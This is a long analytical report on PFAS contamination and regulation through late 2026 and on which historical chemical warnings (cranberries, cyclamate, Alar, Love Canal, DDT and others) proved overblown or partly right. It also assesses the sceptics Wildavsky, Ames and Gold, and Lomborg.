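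### PFAS in everybody's blood

PFAS contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. They repel water, grease and dirt, so manufacturers use them in rain jackets, fast-food packaging, cosmetics and coated pans. Researchers have studied two PFAS far more than the rest. DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA, or C8, after its eight carbon atoms) to make Teflon. The chemistry behind 3M's Scotchgard fabric protector and some firefighting foams produced perfluorooctane sulfonic acid (PFOS).

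Donald Taves, a toxicologist at the University of Rochester, reported in 1968 that human blood contained a form of fluorine that did not behave like ordinary fluoride. In 1976 he and two colleagues found that it resembled PFOA and suggested that it came from consumer products. In unpublished tests for 3M in 1978, rhesus monkeys received 4.5 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram of body weight a day. All of them died or had to be killed within seven weeks. In later experiments, rats dosed with PFOS during pregnancy gave birth to live pups that soon died. These doses were far higher than people get from ordinary products, so the experiments showed that PFOS could cause harm but not how likely it was to harm people at ordinary exposures.

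In May 2000, after discussions with the EPA, 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS. By then, its chemists had found the compound in blood-bank samples from across the United States. A year later, John Giesy and Kurunthachalam Kannan reported PFOS in wildlife around the world, including polar bears, much as Jensen had found PCBs in Swedish animals. Average PFOS in American blood fell from about 30 micrograms per litre in 1999–2000 to about 4 in 2017–2018. This drop is good evidence that 3M's products had been a major source of exposure, but it doesn't show whether the earlier levels had made anyone ill.

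### The C8 Science Panel

The best evidence on illness came from a lawsuit. In 2001 people living near DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia sued over PFOA in their drinking water. Under a settlement the court approved in February 2005, the two sides left the question of whether PFOA causes disease to three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel. The panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) describes the arrangement. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link", meaning that a connection between PFOA and the disease among the residents was more likely than not.

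Claims Journal (2012) reported that DuPont would have to spend up to $235 million on medical monitoring if the panel found probable links between PFOA and disease. Residents, in turn, lost the right to bring claims over any disease the panel did not link to PFOA, according to West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*.

Settlement money also paid for a survey in 2005 and 2006. About 69,000 people who had drunk the water for at least a year filled in questionnaires and gave blood, and each received about $400. Their blood contained 83 micrograms of PFOA per litre on average, compared with 2 to 5 in the general population, according to the Vermont Department of Health's summary of the project.

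A single blood test is weak evidence of whether PFOA causes disease, because it doesn't show whether the exposure came before the illness. Kidney disease, for example, may itself raise the level of PFOA in the blood by slowing its removal from the body. The panel's researchers therefore estimated each person's exposure year by year from the plant's emissions, the movement of PFOA through air and groundwater, and where the person had lived. They followed about 32,000 adults, including plant workers, and checked reported diagnoses against medical records.

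In 2012 the panel announced probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis (an inflammation of the bowel) and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with the other cancers it considered. *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health following the assessments* (Steenland 2020), a review by former panel members and collaborators, describes the wide range of exposures as an advantage but notes that the study had no unexposed group comparable to the general American population. Clair Patterson had raised a similar problem with earlier studies of lead.

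"More likely than not" is the standard of a civil court, and is lower than the one most scientists use for an established cause. The cancer findings also depended on few cases, with only 17 in the main analysis of testicular cancer. By 2020 Steenland and his co-authors considered the evidence on both cancers supportive but not definitive. They found a consistent association with cholesterol but no evidence of more heart disease, and they called the thyroid evidence suggestive but uneven. The cholesterol finding is odd because PFOA tends to lower cholesterol in laboratory animals. The panel's findings have held up reasonably well, but not all six links are proven.

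### Weaker vaccine responses and the IARC verdicts

An effect on vaccination that was not among the panel's six conditions has since become central to regulation. In 2012 Philippe Grandjean and colleagues reported on 587 children in the Faroe Islands, where people take in PFAS partly from seafood. Children with twice the PFAS in their blood at age five had about half the antibodies against tetanus and diphtheria at age seven. Animal experiments also showed weaker antibody responses, and in 2016 the US National Toxicology Program classed PFOA and PFOS as presumed immune hazards to humans. Fewer antibodies should mean less protection, but studies of infections have given inconsistent results. The evidence that PFAS weaken vaccine responses is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause more infections.

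IARC assessed PFOA and PFOS in November 2023. It put PFOA in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", because there was sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people, including suppression of the immune system and changes in how cells regulate their genes. The evidence for kidney and testicular cancer in people was limited. IARC put PFOS in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", because its animal evidence was limited and its evidence in people inadequate. The statement "PFAS cause cancer" is therefore right that PFOA is a cancer hazard, but it overstates the evidence for PFOS and nearly every other member of the family.

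The proposed European restriction covers around 14,000 PFAS, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a law firm's briefing. dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors found most PFAS are unregistered, so the EU has little information about their possible dangers. The well-supported warning about the family as a whole is that these chemicals, or the products they break down into, last a very long time. Claims about toxicity have to be judged compound by compound, and most remain unresolved. Manufacturers argue, for instance, that the molecules in solid fluoropolymers such as Teflon are too large for the body to absorb. That is plausible for a finished pan, but companies used PFOA to make Teflon, and the pollution in West Virginia came from the factory.

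### The law in late 2026

American and European regulators have dealt with this gap in knowledge differently. In April 2024 the EPA limited PFOA and PFOS in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion each, and PFHxS, PFNA and GenX (which replaced PFOA in making Teflon) to 10 each. It also limited mixtures of the last three and PFBS through a hazard index, which divides each compound's concentration by its own health-based level and adds up the results. The total may not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and GenX would meet both individual limits, but its hazard index would be too high, at 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

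EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would keep the 2024 rule's PFOA and PFOS limits but let water suppliers ask for two more years to comply, until 2031. A second proposal would rescind the other limits and the mixture rule. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reported that neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026, so the 2024 requirements still stood.

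Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) explains that the EPA presents the second proposal as a procedural correction, not a new assessment of the science. The proposal is therefore not evidence that the agency now thinks the warnings were overblown. The alleged error is that the EPA proposed limits at the same time as it proposed to regulate the compounds at all, when the law arguably requires two separate steps. Water utilities and industry have made the same argument in a lawsuit against the 2024 rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 18 September 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* predicts that the PFOA and PFOS limits will survive but the others may not.

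The EU is considering a restriction on the whole PFAS family. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed an almost complete ban in 2023. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee backed EU-wide action in March 2026, and on 19 November its socio-economic committee supported a ban with exemptions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), most uses would end after 18 months, some would get longer, and eight sectors that the committee did not examine closely, including military and some medical uses, would be temporarily exempt. The European Commission still has to draft the binding text, expected in early 2027 according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), and member states must then vote on it.

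A group ban keeps companies from replacing a restricted compound with a similar one that nobody has tested. It will also almost certainly cover some harmless compounds, and regulators can't tell how many without testing them.

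## Which chemical warnings were overblown or only partly right?

The main claims in the warnings about lead, asbestos, benzene and PCBs held up, but those in some equally famous warnings did not. Researchers later found little or no sign of the harm people had feared from cranberries, the sweetener cyclamate, coffee and the drug Bendectin. The apple spray Alar, the dioxin at Times Beach, the waste dump at Love Canal and the insecticide DDT were real hazards, but for each, later evidence weakened at least one claim about human health or left it unproven.

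### Overblown warnings

On 9 November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, Arthur Flemming, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, urged a halt to sales of cranberries grown in Washington or Oregon in the previous two seasons. Some growers there had used the weedkiller amitrole, which caused thyroid tumours in rats. The Harvard Crimson (1959) noted that most of the crop came from other states and was uncontaminated, but officials told shoppers to avoid berries of unknown origin. Sales of fresh cranberries fell by 73%, according to *Cranberry scare of 1959*. Flemming was right about the contamination and the rats. But amitrole causes these tumours by disturbing thyroid hormones, and IARC's panel concluded in 2001 that doses too low to do that should not cause thyroid cancer in people. The American Council on Science and Health's *How The Thanksgiving Cranberry Scare Of '59 Created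 The Chemophobia Movement* equates the rats' dose with eating 15,000 pounds of cranberries a day. The council is an advocacy group, but the danger would be negligible even if the true figure were far lower. Hansen and Tickner, who asked for strong evidence of no risk at all, list the case as one where "the jury is still out".

Cyclamate sweetened many American diet drinks in the 1960s, usually mixed with saccharin. In 1969 its manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, reported bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of the mixture for up to two years. The government announced a ban that October. According to ChemistryViews' *The Saccharin Saga*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw no indication that the mixture would cause cancer in people. It acted because of the Delaney Clause, a 1958 rule that no food additive is safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. There was also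 some evidence against cyclamate alone, although its defenders often say that the case depended on the Abbott experiment. The Sciences, a magazine, reported at the time that an FDA chemist had found bladder cancers in 3 of 23 rats fed pure cyclamate. But more than two dozen later animal studies found no such effect, and an FDA committee concluded in 1984 that cyclamate does not cause cancer. The National Academy of Sciences largely agreed in 1985, though it left open whether cyclamate might strengthen the effect of other carcinogens. The European Union allows cyclamate, but the FDA has never readmitted it.

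In March 1981 Brian MacMahon and colleagues at Harvard compared 369 patients who had pancreatic cancer with 644 other patients. People who drank up to two cups of coffee a day had 1.8 times the risk of those who drank none, and people who drank three or more had 2.7 times the risk. The team estimated that coffee might account for as much as half of all pancreatic cancer, which killed about 20,000 Americans a year, but wrote that others should check the association before anyone seriously considered it causal. In The Epi Monitor's interview *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, MacMahon said that he had stopped drinking coffee and that, if forced to choose, he thought the link was more likely real than not. No authority acted on the finding. A 1985 study with a better comparison group found a much weaker association that could have been due to chance, and MacMahon's own second study, published in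 1986, did not reproduce the strong association. In 2016 IARC's panel judged that the evidence suggests coffee does not cause pancreatic cancer, a kind of conclusion IARC seldom reaches.

Bendectin was a pill for nausea in pregnancy, and at its peak up to a quarter of pregnant American women took it. From the late 1960s doctors wrote to medical journals about babies with birth defects whose mothers had used it. By 1983 the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, faced more than 300 lawsuits, and it withdrew the drug that June. *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014) reports that the company's insurance had risen to $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its income from the drug. In its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale* (1999), the FDA accepted that safety was not the reason for the withdrawal.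 Two pooled analyses, of 17 and 27 studies, found no link with birth defects, and the FDA approved the same combination under a new name in 2013. The alarm may have done harm. Hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. But the second period starts two years before the withdrawal, so the loss of the drug can't explain the whole rise.

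### Partly right warnings

Growers sprayed Alar (daminozide) on apples to make them firmer and redder. Some of it breaks down into UDMH, a chemical that caused tumours in mice, but the early tests were poor. The American Council on Science and Health (2009) objects that the mice received several times the maximum tolerated dose, the most that animals can take without serious harm from the dose itself. The EPA proposed a ban in 1985 but dropped it after scientific advisers criticised the data. Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, then ran new tests, which also produced tumours. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seeks Ban on Pesticide for Peanuts, Apples* (1989) reported that the EPA moved to ban Alar on 1 February 1989. That was more than three weeks before a television programme drew wide attention to a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. Uniroyal stopped selling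 Alar for food crops in June, and EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) announced the formal end of those uses in November.

The dispute was mainly about the size of the risk. The EPA estimated that a lifetime of exposure to Alar would cause 45 extra cancers per million people. NRDC estimated that exposure in the first six years of life would eventually cause cancer in 4,700 to 6,000 of the country's 22 million preschool children, or about 250 per million. Because these periods differ, it is fairer to compare NRDC's estimate with the EPA's figure for children, which Education Week gave as 9 per million from 18 months of exposure. That is 6 per million for each year of exposure, compared with about 42 for NRDC, or about a sevenfold gap. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, a contributor's post that sides with NRDC, calls the two estimates "remarkably similar" because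 they differ only about fivefold, but that ratio compares a lifetime of exposure with six years of it.

Diet explains a small part of this gap. NRDC used a smaller but more relevant government survey from 1985, in which preschoolers ate 30% more fruit than in the 1977 survey that the EPA used. Most of the gap probably came from the assumed potency of UDMH. NRDC used a value that the EPA itself had published in 1987 from the early mouse tests, and Uniroyal's new tests implied a lower one. NRDC was right that UDMH was a plausible carcinogen and that regulators should look at children separately, but its estimate of the number of cancers was probably much too high. IARC lists UDMH as "possibly carcinogenic", and according to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the EPA kept daminozide in its "probable" class even though some later tests found no effect. A recent European assessment, *Peer review of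 the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance daminozide*, cut the acceptable daily intake to about a twenty-sixth of its previous value because of damage to the ovaries and bile ducts of rats, not because of cancer.

In the 1970s a contractor sprayed the dirt roads of Times Beach, Missouri, with waste oil to keep down dust. The oil contained dioxin, and tests in late 1982 found soil levels far above the one part per billion that federal health officials considered worrying. The government bought out the town of about 2,000 people the next year. The warning that dioxin causes cancer proved right, and IARC moved its most toxic form to Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans) in 1997. Whether living in Times Beach was dangerous enough to justify the evacuation is still disputed. Vernon Houk, the federal official who had recommended it, said in 1991 that it looked unnecessary in hindsight.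 But in 2012 the EPA set a safe daily dose for dioxin that implies soil limits well below one part per billion.

By 1953, Hooker Chemical had buried about 20,000 tonnes of chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. A school and houses later went up on and around the site, and by the late 1970s chemicals were seeping into basements. The authorities moved more than 200 families in 1978 and offered to move about 700 more in 1980. Nobody seriously disputes the contamination, but the evidence on illness is mixed. State researchers who traced about 5,000 former residents reported in 2009 that the residents had no more cancer overall than other people in upstate New York. In a companion study, babies born there before the evacuation were premature more often than expected. The researchers had little information on each family's exposure, so they could have missed a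 modest effect on a particular disease.

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that DDT was killing birds and might cause cancer in people. The claim about birds proved right. In 1967 Derek Ratcliffe reported that the shells of British peregrine eggs had thinned since the late 1940s, when farmers began to use DDT. In later experiments, captive birds fed DDE, the main substance DDT breaks down into, also laid eggs with thinner shells. According to *Perils of paradigm*, a paper on chemical regulation, a court order in January 1971 essentially forced the EPA to act. The agency banned most uses in 1972, and peregrines and bald eagles have since recovered. The evidence on human cancer is much weaker. IARC has classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic" (Group 2A) since 2015, but with only limited evidence that it causes liver cancer, testicular cancer or non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people. Most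 studies of breast cancer found no link, although a few that measured exposure early in life did.

### Why these warnings failed

The cranberry, cyclamate and Alar warnings all depended on large doses given to animals. Toxicologists use such doses for a good reason, which is that small tests often miss small risks. If a chemical gives tumours to one rat in 20, a test on 60 rats will miss it about 5% of the time, and detecting a risk of one in 10,000 would take many thousands of animals. But it is hard to extrapolate from large doses to ordinary ones. In the cyclamate experiment, 8 of 60 rats (about 13%) developed tumours, by ChemistryViews' count. EBSCO's *Artificial Sweetener Cyclamate Is Introduced* equates the dose with 350 bottles of diet cola a day, at least 100 times what even heavy users drank. If harm were proportional to dose, a heavy user would have had roughly a 1 in 800 chance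 of bladder cancer, a serious problem for so common a product, but if cyclamate were harmless below some threshold higher than that intake, the chance would be zero.

Rats can also respond differently from people, as they did to saccharin. But high-dose tests are sometimes right. Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, caused a rare liver cancer in rats before doctors recognised the same cancer in factory workers in 1974.

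The coffee warning failed because of the comparison group in a single study. MacMahon's team chose this group from other patients of the doctors treating the cancer patients. Many of these doctors were gastroenterologists, and Martin, in *Example*, a teaching page on bias, points out that their other patients had probably cut down on coffee because of stomach trouble. The team also left out from this group patients with diseases linked to smoking or alcohol, who tend to drink more coffee. Both choices made the cancer patients' ordinary coffee drinking look unusually high.

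Even a small bias could have produced the association. Among the men, 207 cancer patients drank coffee and 9 did not, while in the comparison group 275 did and 32 did not, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7 (207/9 divided by 275/32). If 19 of the 307 men in the comparison group had given up coffee because of their illness, counting them as coffee drinkers would lower the ratio to 1.0. MacMahon replied that he had asked about coffee drinking before the illness began, and that the association weakened but remained when he excluded patients with stomach and bowel disorders. These were reasonable answers, but only a new study with different comparison groups could test them. The 1985 study recruited its comparison group by telephoning people at random, and its ratio was 1.4.

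A small study misled people at Love Canal. In May 1980 Dante Picciano, a biologist working for the EPA, reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, but he had not tested a comparison group at the same time. The report caused panic, and within days the government offered to move the remaining families. Federal researchers later compared residents with people elsewhere in the city and found no difference in chromosome abnormalities.

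Bendectin was suspected in many cases of birth defects, but many such cases would be expected by coincidence. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect, even when their mothers take no drug. If a quarter of the mothers of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in America in 1980 had taken Bendectin, some 27,000 of those babies would have had both a birth defect and a mother who had used the drug, even if it was harmless. Letters about individual babies could not show that the true number was higher. Such letters had helped reveal thalidomide's harm because it caused limb defects that doctors otherwise hardly ever saw. The national rate of birth defects after Bendectin was withdrawn was a better test. If the drug had doubled the risk, the rate should have fallen by about a fifth, but Slaughter and colleagues report that it stayed the same. A small rise in one rare defect could still have gone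 unnoticed in the national total, so the pooled studies also matter.

People also confused detecting a chemical with showing that it was dangerous. As tests become more sensitive, chemists find more contaminated food even if the food hasn't changed. The Delaney Clause encouraged this confusion because it made no allowance for dose. (Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, but it still covers food additives.) In 1989, for example, officials said growers had treated only about 5% of the apple crop with Alar. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, used a more sensitive test than the government's and found Alar in 55% of raw apples. But the amounts were small, and SourceWatch's *Alar and apples* reports that the cancer risk Consumers Union calculated from its own tests was only 5 per million, about a ninth of the EPA's estimate.

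The table scores each claim separately, as of late 2026.

| Case | Claim | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranberries | Weedkiller residue could give people cancer | Official warning, 1959 | Overblown |
| Cyclamate | Normal use causes bladder cancer | US ban, 1969 | Overblown |
| Coffee | Coffee causes much of pancreatic cancer | None | Overblown |
| Bendectin | The drug causes birth defects | Withdrawn 1983, approved again 2013 | Overblown |
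| Alar | Its breakdown product can cause cancer | Food uses cancelled, 1989 | Vindicated in animals, unresolved in people |
| Alar | About 250 in a million preschoolers will get cancer from it | As above | Probably overblown |
| Times Beach | Dioxin causes cancer | Town bought out, 1983 | Vindicated |
| Times Beach | The town was too dangerous to live in | As above | Unresolved |
| Love Canal | Buried waste was contaminating homes | Evacuations, 1978 and 1980 | Vindicated |
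| Love Canal | Residents had damaged chromosomes and more cancer | As above | Overblown on present evidence |
| Love Canal | The waste harmed pregnancies | As above | Unresolved |
| DDT | It harms wild birds | Most US uses banned, 1972 | Vindicated |
| DDT | It causes cancer in people | As above | Unresolved (IARC Group 2A) |

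## How did Wildavsky, Ames and Lomborg score the scares?

Sceptics have tallied cases like cranberries and Alar to argue that most alarms about chemicals are wrong. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, judged famous alarms one at a time. Bruce Ames, a Berkeley biochemist, and Lois Gold, who ran a database of animal cancer tests, ranked chemicals by how close people's doses came to the doses that gave rodents tumours. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who taught statistics, drew on Ames and Gold's work in a bestselling 2001 book.

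### Wildavsky's case studies

Wildavsky's *But is it true?* (1995), published two years after his death, covers more than a dozen controversies, from the 1959 cranberry scare to global warming. He wanted to know whether people without scientific training could work out for themselves if an alarm was justified. According to *Balance in the Earth*, historian Alan Brinkley's review in The New Republic, Wildavsky recruited undergraduates and graduate students, none of them scientists, and supervised them as they read the studies behind each case.

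They found no danger nearly as serious as environmentalists had claimed. Wildavsky concluded that the ban on DDT had done "more harm than good" and that asbestos in schools posed no detectable danger to children. He considered acid rain a significant threat only in a few places, such as some high-altitude forests. He thought that Love Canal and Times Beach had posed no significant danger to residents, and that Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up such sites, was mostly a waste of money. He saw no credible evidence for fears of global warming. His one concession was that unrestrained growth in emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy ozone, was unwise. Even so, he saw no clear evidence of global ozone loss and expected any loss to do little or no harm.

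The publisher of Wildavsky's *But Is It True?* quotes a newspaper review that sums up his verdict on claims of catastrophe, except ozone, as "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". An unproven claim is unresolved, not overblown like a false or negligible one, so counting all three as failures will exaggerate how often warnings are wrong.

Brinkley mainly objected that Wildavsky had chosen his cases selectively. His claim that the book ignored air and water pollution is too strong, because it has chapters on acid rain and on arsenic in drinking water. But it has none on lead in petrol, benzene or urban soot. Almost all of its cases had already led to strong government action, so the book mostly left out warnings that governments had ignored.

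Wildavsky's best argument was that acting on weak evidence can itself do harm. In their Econlib article, he and his son Adam object that the precautionary principle, the rule that the threat of serious harm may justify action before the evidence is complete, ignores the harm regulation can do to health. They cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. That figure is doubtful as a guide to policy, because healthier people also tend to earn more. But regulation can do harm, as the withdrawal of the pregnancy drug Bendectin may have done, and it is reasonable to weigh its harms against its benefits.

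The article is less convincing where it claims that current estimates of risk from low exposures have "no validity whatsoever". If so, they can't show that the risk is negligible either. Wildavsky wanted regulators to act on probable harm instead of possible harm. That rule assigns the burden of proof, and a warning that fails to meet it could still be true.

### Asbestos in schools

In 1986 Congress required American schools to inspect their buildings for asbestos and plan how to manage it. Many schools went further and removed it at great expense. Wildavsky covered this case and Alar in a chapter called "No Runs, No Hits, All Errors". Reviewers who later examined the sceptics' lists counted asbestos in schools as a real risk, but they were judging how hazardous the fibre is rather than how much of it pupils were exposed to, which was Wildavsky's measure.

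Intact asbestos in a ceiling or around a pipe releases few fibres. In 1991 the Health Effects Institute, a research body with government and industry funding, put the average level in schools at about 0.0005 fibres per millilitre of air. It extrapolated from studies of asbestos workers and estimated the number of people who would eventually die of cancer from various exposures:

| Exposure | Fibres per millilitre | Deaths per million people exposed |
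|---|---|---|
| Pupil from age 5 to 18, average school | 0.0005 | 6 |
| Pupil from age 5 to 18, high level | 0.005 | 60 |
| Worker for 20 years, level typical around 1990 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Worker for 20 years, level typical of old factories | 10 | 200,000 |

If 15 million pupils had spent their school years at the average level, about 90 would die as a result. About 3 million of them would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra deaths. Wildavsky was therefore right that the danger to pupils was undetectable, but that doesn't mean it was zero. Children are also more vulnerable than adults to the same dose, because they have more years ahead in which a slow cancer can develop. A British government committee estimated in 2013 that a child first exposed at age 5 has about 3.5 times the lifetime risk of mesothelioma of an adult first exposed at 25.

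Caretakers and builders who drill or cut asbestos material breathe far more fibres than pupils do, and Wisconsin researchers reported mesothelioma among school maintenance workers in 1991. In 1990 the EPA told building owners that removal was often not their best course and that bad removal, which releases fibres, could create a danger where there had been none. The warning about asbestos was right for people who disturb it but overblown for pupils in undisturbed classrooms. Wildavsky's chapter covers only the risk to students.

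### The HERP index

Ames invented the standard bacterial test for chemicals that damage genes, and in 1977 he and Arlene Blum warned that a flame retardant in children's pyjamas might cause cancer. By the 1980s he thought regulators relied too much on animal tests.

*Ranking Possible Carcinogenic Hazards*, by Ames, Magaw and Gold (1987), reported that of 392 chemicals tested in both rats and mice, 226 (58%) caused tumours in at least one species. The rate was 45% for natural chemicals and 60% for synthetic ones. Of the 226, 96 caused tumours in only one species. Rats and mice are closely related, so this is a reason to doubt that tests on either species reliably predict which chemicals cause cancer in people.

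So many chemicals may have tested positive because researchers mostly test suspicious ones, but Ames and his colleagues preferred another explanation. Laboratories give animals nearly toxic doses, which kill cells. Neighbouring cells divide to replace the dead ones, and each division can produce a mutation. A chemical that causes cancer only in this way might be harmless at doses too low to kill cells. Their explanation probably applies to some chemicals, but not to most. In 1988 David Hoel and colleagues reviewed federal rodent studies and found that tissue damage could account for all the tumours in only a small minority of those with positive results.

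Ames and his colleagues also pointed out that plants make their own pesticides against insects and fungi. Americans ate about 150 micrograms of synthetic residues a day, and at least 10,000 times as much natural pesticide by weight, or about 1.5 grams. Weight alone does not measure danger, because some carcinogens are millions of times as potent as others. They therefore proposed an index, the Human Exposure/Rodent Potency index, or HERP, that combines dose and potency:

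HERP (%) = 100 × (daily human dose in milligrams ÷ 70 kg) ÷ TD50

TD50 is the daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that halves the share of animals that stay free of tumours over a standard lifetime. If no animals would get tumours without the chemical, this dose gives tumours to half of them. The lower the TD50, the more potent the carcinogen. A HERP of 100% means that a person's daily dose per kilogram of body weight equals the TD50.

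A later table from the same research group, *Ranking Possible Cancer Hazards from Rodent Carcinogens*, has the figures for a natural chemical in coffee and for DDT:

| | Caffeic acid in coffee | DDT in food before the 1972 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily dose | 20.8 mg | 0.0138 mg |
| Dose per kg of body weight | 0.297 mg | 0.000197 mg |
| TD50 | 297 mg per kg | 12.8 mg per kg |
| HERP | 0.1% | 0.0015% |

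DDT is about 23 times as potent as caffeic acid in rodents, but Americans consumed about 1,500 times as much caffeic acid. Coffee therefore scores about 65 times as high as DDT. It also scores about 100 times as high as UDMH, the breakdown product that caused the alarm over Alar.

The index is most useful as a test of consistency. If risk falls in a straight line with dose, as regulators commonly assume, caffeic acid should cause cancer in about one coffee drinker in 2,000, a risk no regulator would accept from a synthetic pesticide. Yet studies of people have not found that coffee causes cancer overall. Either the straight-line assumption or the rat test must be misleading for caffeic acid, so regulators need another reason to trust the same method for a pesticide.

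The coffee example also weakens the index, because its rankings depend on the same rodent tests. Ames and colleagues acknowledged that HERP should not be read as a direct estimate of human risk, and they offered it only for setting priorities. But even a ranking can be wrong if rodent tests overstate the danger of one chemical and understate that of another.

### The critics' replies

Perera and Boffetta (1988) made the most detailed reply, in *Perspectives on Comparing Risks of Environmental Carcinogens*. They objected that the 1987 ranking compared average intakes of synthetic residues with full daily servings of natural foods, including some that few Americans ate, such as dried squid and comfrey tea. The figures for DDT and PCBs also dated from after the bans, so the low scores partly reflected successful regulation. Some of the "natural" carcinogens came from human activity, such as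 nitrosamines from the preservatives in bacon. When Perera and Boffetta used average daily exposures throughout, many synthetic pollutants scored comparably to natural carcinogens in food.

The group's rankings depended heavily on the exposures it chose. In 1987 it scored a daily 5-gram serving of brown mustard at 0.07%, more than 200 times the score for DDT residues. Its later table used the average American's mustard intake, about 19 milligrams a day, and DDT intake from before the ban. Mustard then scored 0.0003%, about a fifth of DDT's score. The critics were right about this part of the ranking. But coffee, lettuce and orange juice still scored well above DDT at average intakes, so the broader point about natural chemicals still held.

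Perera and Boffetta also argued that averages hide people with higher exposures, such as children aged one to six, who took in 5 to 15 times as much Alar for their weight as adults did. They listed several substances, including benzene and asbestos, for which straight-line estimates from high-dose animal tests had agreed with the cancers later seen in people. This is good evidence against discarding such tests altogether, but most of those people were workers with heavy exposures, so it doesn't show whether the estimates hold at the much lower doses in food.

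### Lomborg and the Danish ruling

Lomborg argued in "Our Chemical Fears", a chapter of *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), that cancer was not becoming more common once one allowed for ageing and smoking, and he used the HERP rankings to play down the risk from pesticides. He estimated that pesticides caused about 20 of the 560,000 cancer deaths in the United States each year. Without pesticides, he reasoned, fruit and vegetables would cost more, people would eat 10 to 15% less of them, and about 26,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year.

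Comparing the risks of a pesticide with the risks of doing without it is sensible, but the second figure now looks much too high. In 2010 Boffetta, the critic of HERP, and colleagues reported on almost 480,000 Europeans. Those who ate an extra 200 grams of fruit and vegetables a day had only about 3% less cancer. At that rate, eating 50 grams less would raise cancer by about 0.75%, or some 4,000 deaths a year if deaths rose in proportion to cases. That is still far more than 20. But Lomborg was comparing current farming with farming without any pesticides, which is little help in deciding whether to ban a particular one.

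The dispute over Lomborg's book became a misconduct case in early 2002, when the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty received three complaints, the first from the biologist Kåre Fog. A notice from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, quotes their ruling, *Decision regarding complaints against Bjørn Lomborg* (2003), that "objectively speaking" the book fell within the concept of scientific dishonesty. The committees found that Lomborg had acted against good scientific practice, but not that he had misled readers deliberately or through gross negligence. White (2003), in *Environmentalist accused of scientific dishonesty*, therefore overstated the ruling by reporting that they had found him guilty of scientific dishonesty.

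In December 2003 the Danish science ministry annulled the ruling. The Office of Research Integrity's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004) lists the reasons, including that the committees had no mandate to rule on good scientific practice, had not documented their finding adequately and had published it before hearing Lomborg's comments. The committees dropped the case in March 2004.

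Neither the committees' ruling nor the ministry's annulment helps much in judging the book's chapter on chemicals. The committees relied heavily on critical articles in *Scientific American*, which dealt with climate, energy, population and the loss of species. The ministry did not assess the book's scientific merit.

### Which dismissals held up?

The table gives the position in late 2026. The last column judges the sceptic's claim, not the original warning.

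| Sceptic | Dismissal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wildavsky | Asbestos in schools poses no detectable danger to pupils | Held |
| Wildavsky | Love Canal posed no significant danger to residents | Held for cancer overall, unresolved for pregnancies |
| Wildavsky | Dioxin at Times Beach posed no significant danger to residents | Unresolved |
| Wildavsky | The DDT ban did more harm than good | Poorly supported |
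| Wildavsky | Acid rain does significant harm only in a few places | Partly held |
| Wildavsky | Ozone loss is unproven and would do little harm | Failed |
| Wildavsky | There is no credible evidence for fears of global warming | Failed |
| Ames and Gold | Pesticide residues in food are a minor cancer hazard | Held so far for average diets |
| Ames and Gold | Trichloroethylene in well water is a minor cancer hazard | Failed on the hazard, unresolved on its size |
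| Lomborg | Giving up pesticides would cause far more cancer than it prevents | Plausible, but his figure was too high |

The sceptics did best on traces of synthetic chemicals in food, though HERP covers only cancer. In 2011 Virginia Rauh, Perera and colleagues reported that New York children with more of the insecticide chlorpyrifos in their blood at birth had lower IQs at age seven. Most of their exposure probably came from pest control at home, so the study doesn't show that residues in food lowered IQ, but a low HERP score could not have ruled that out.

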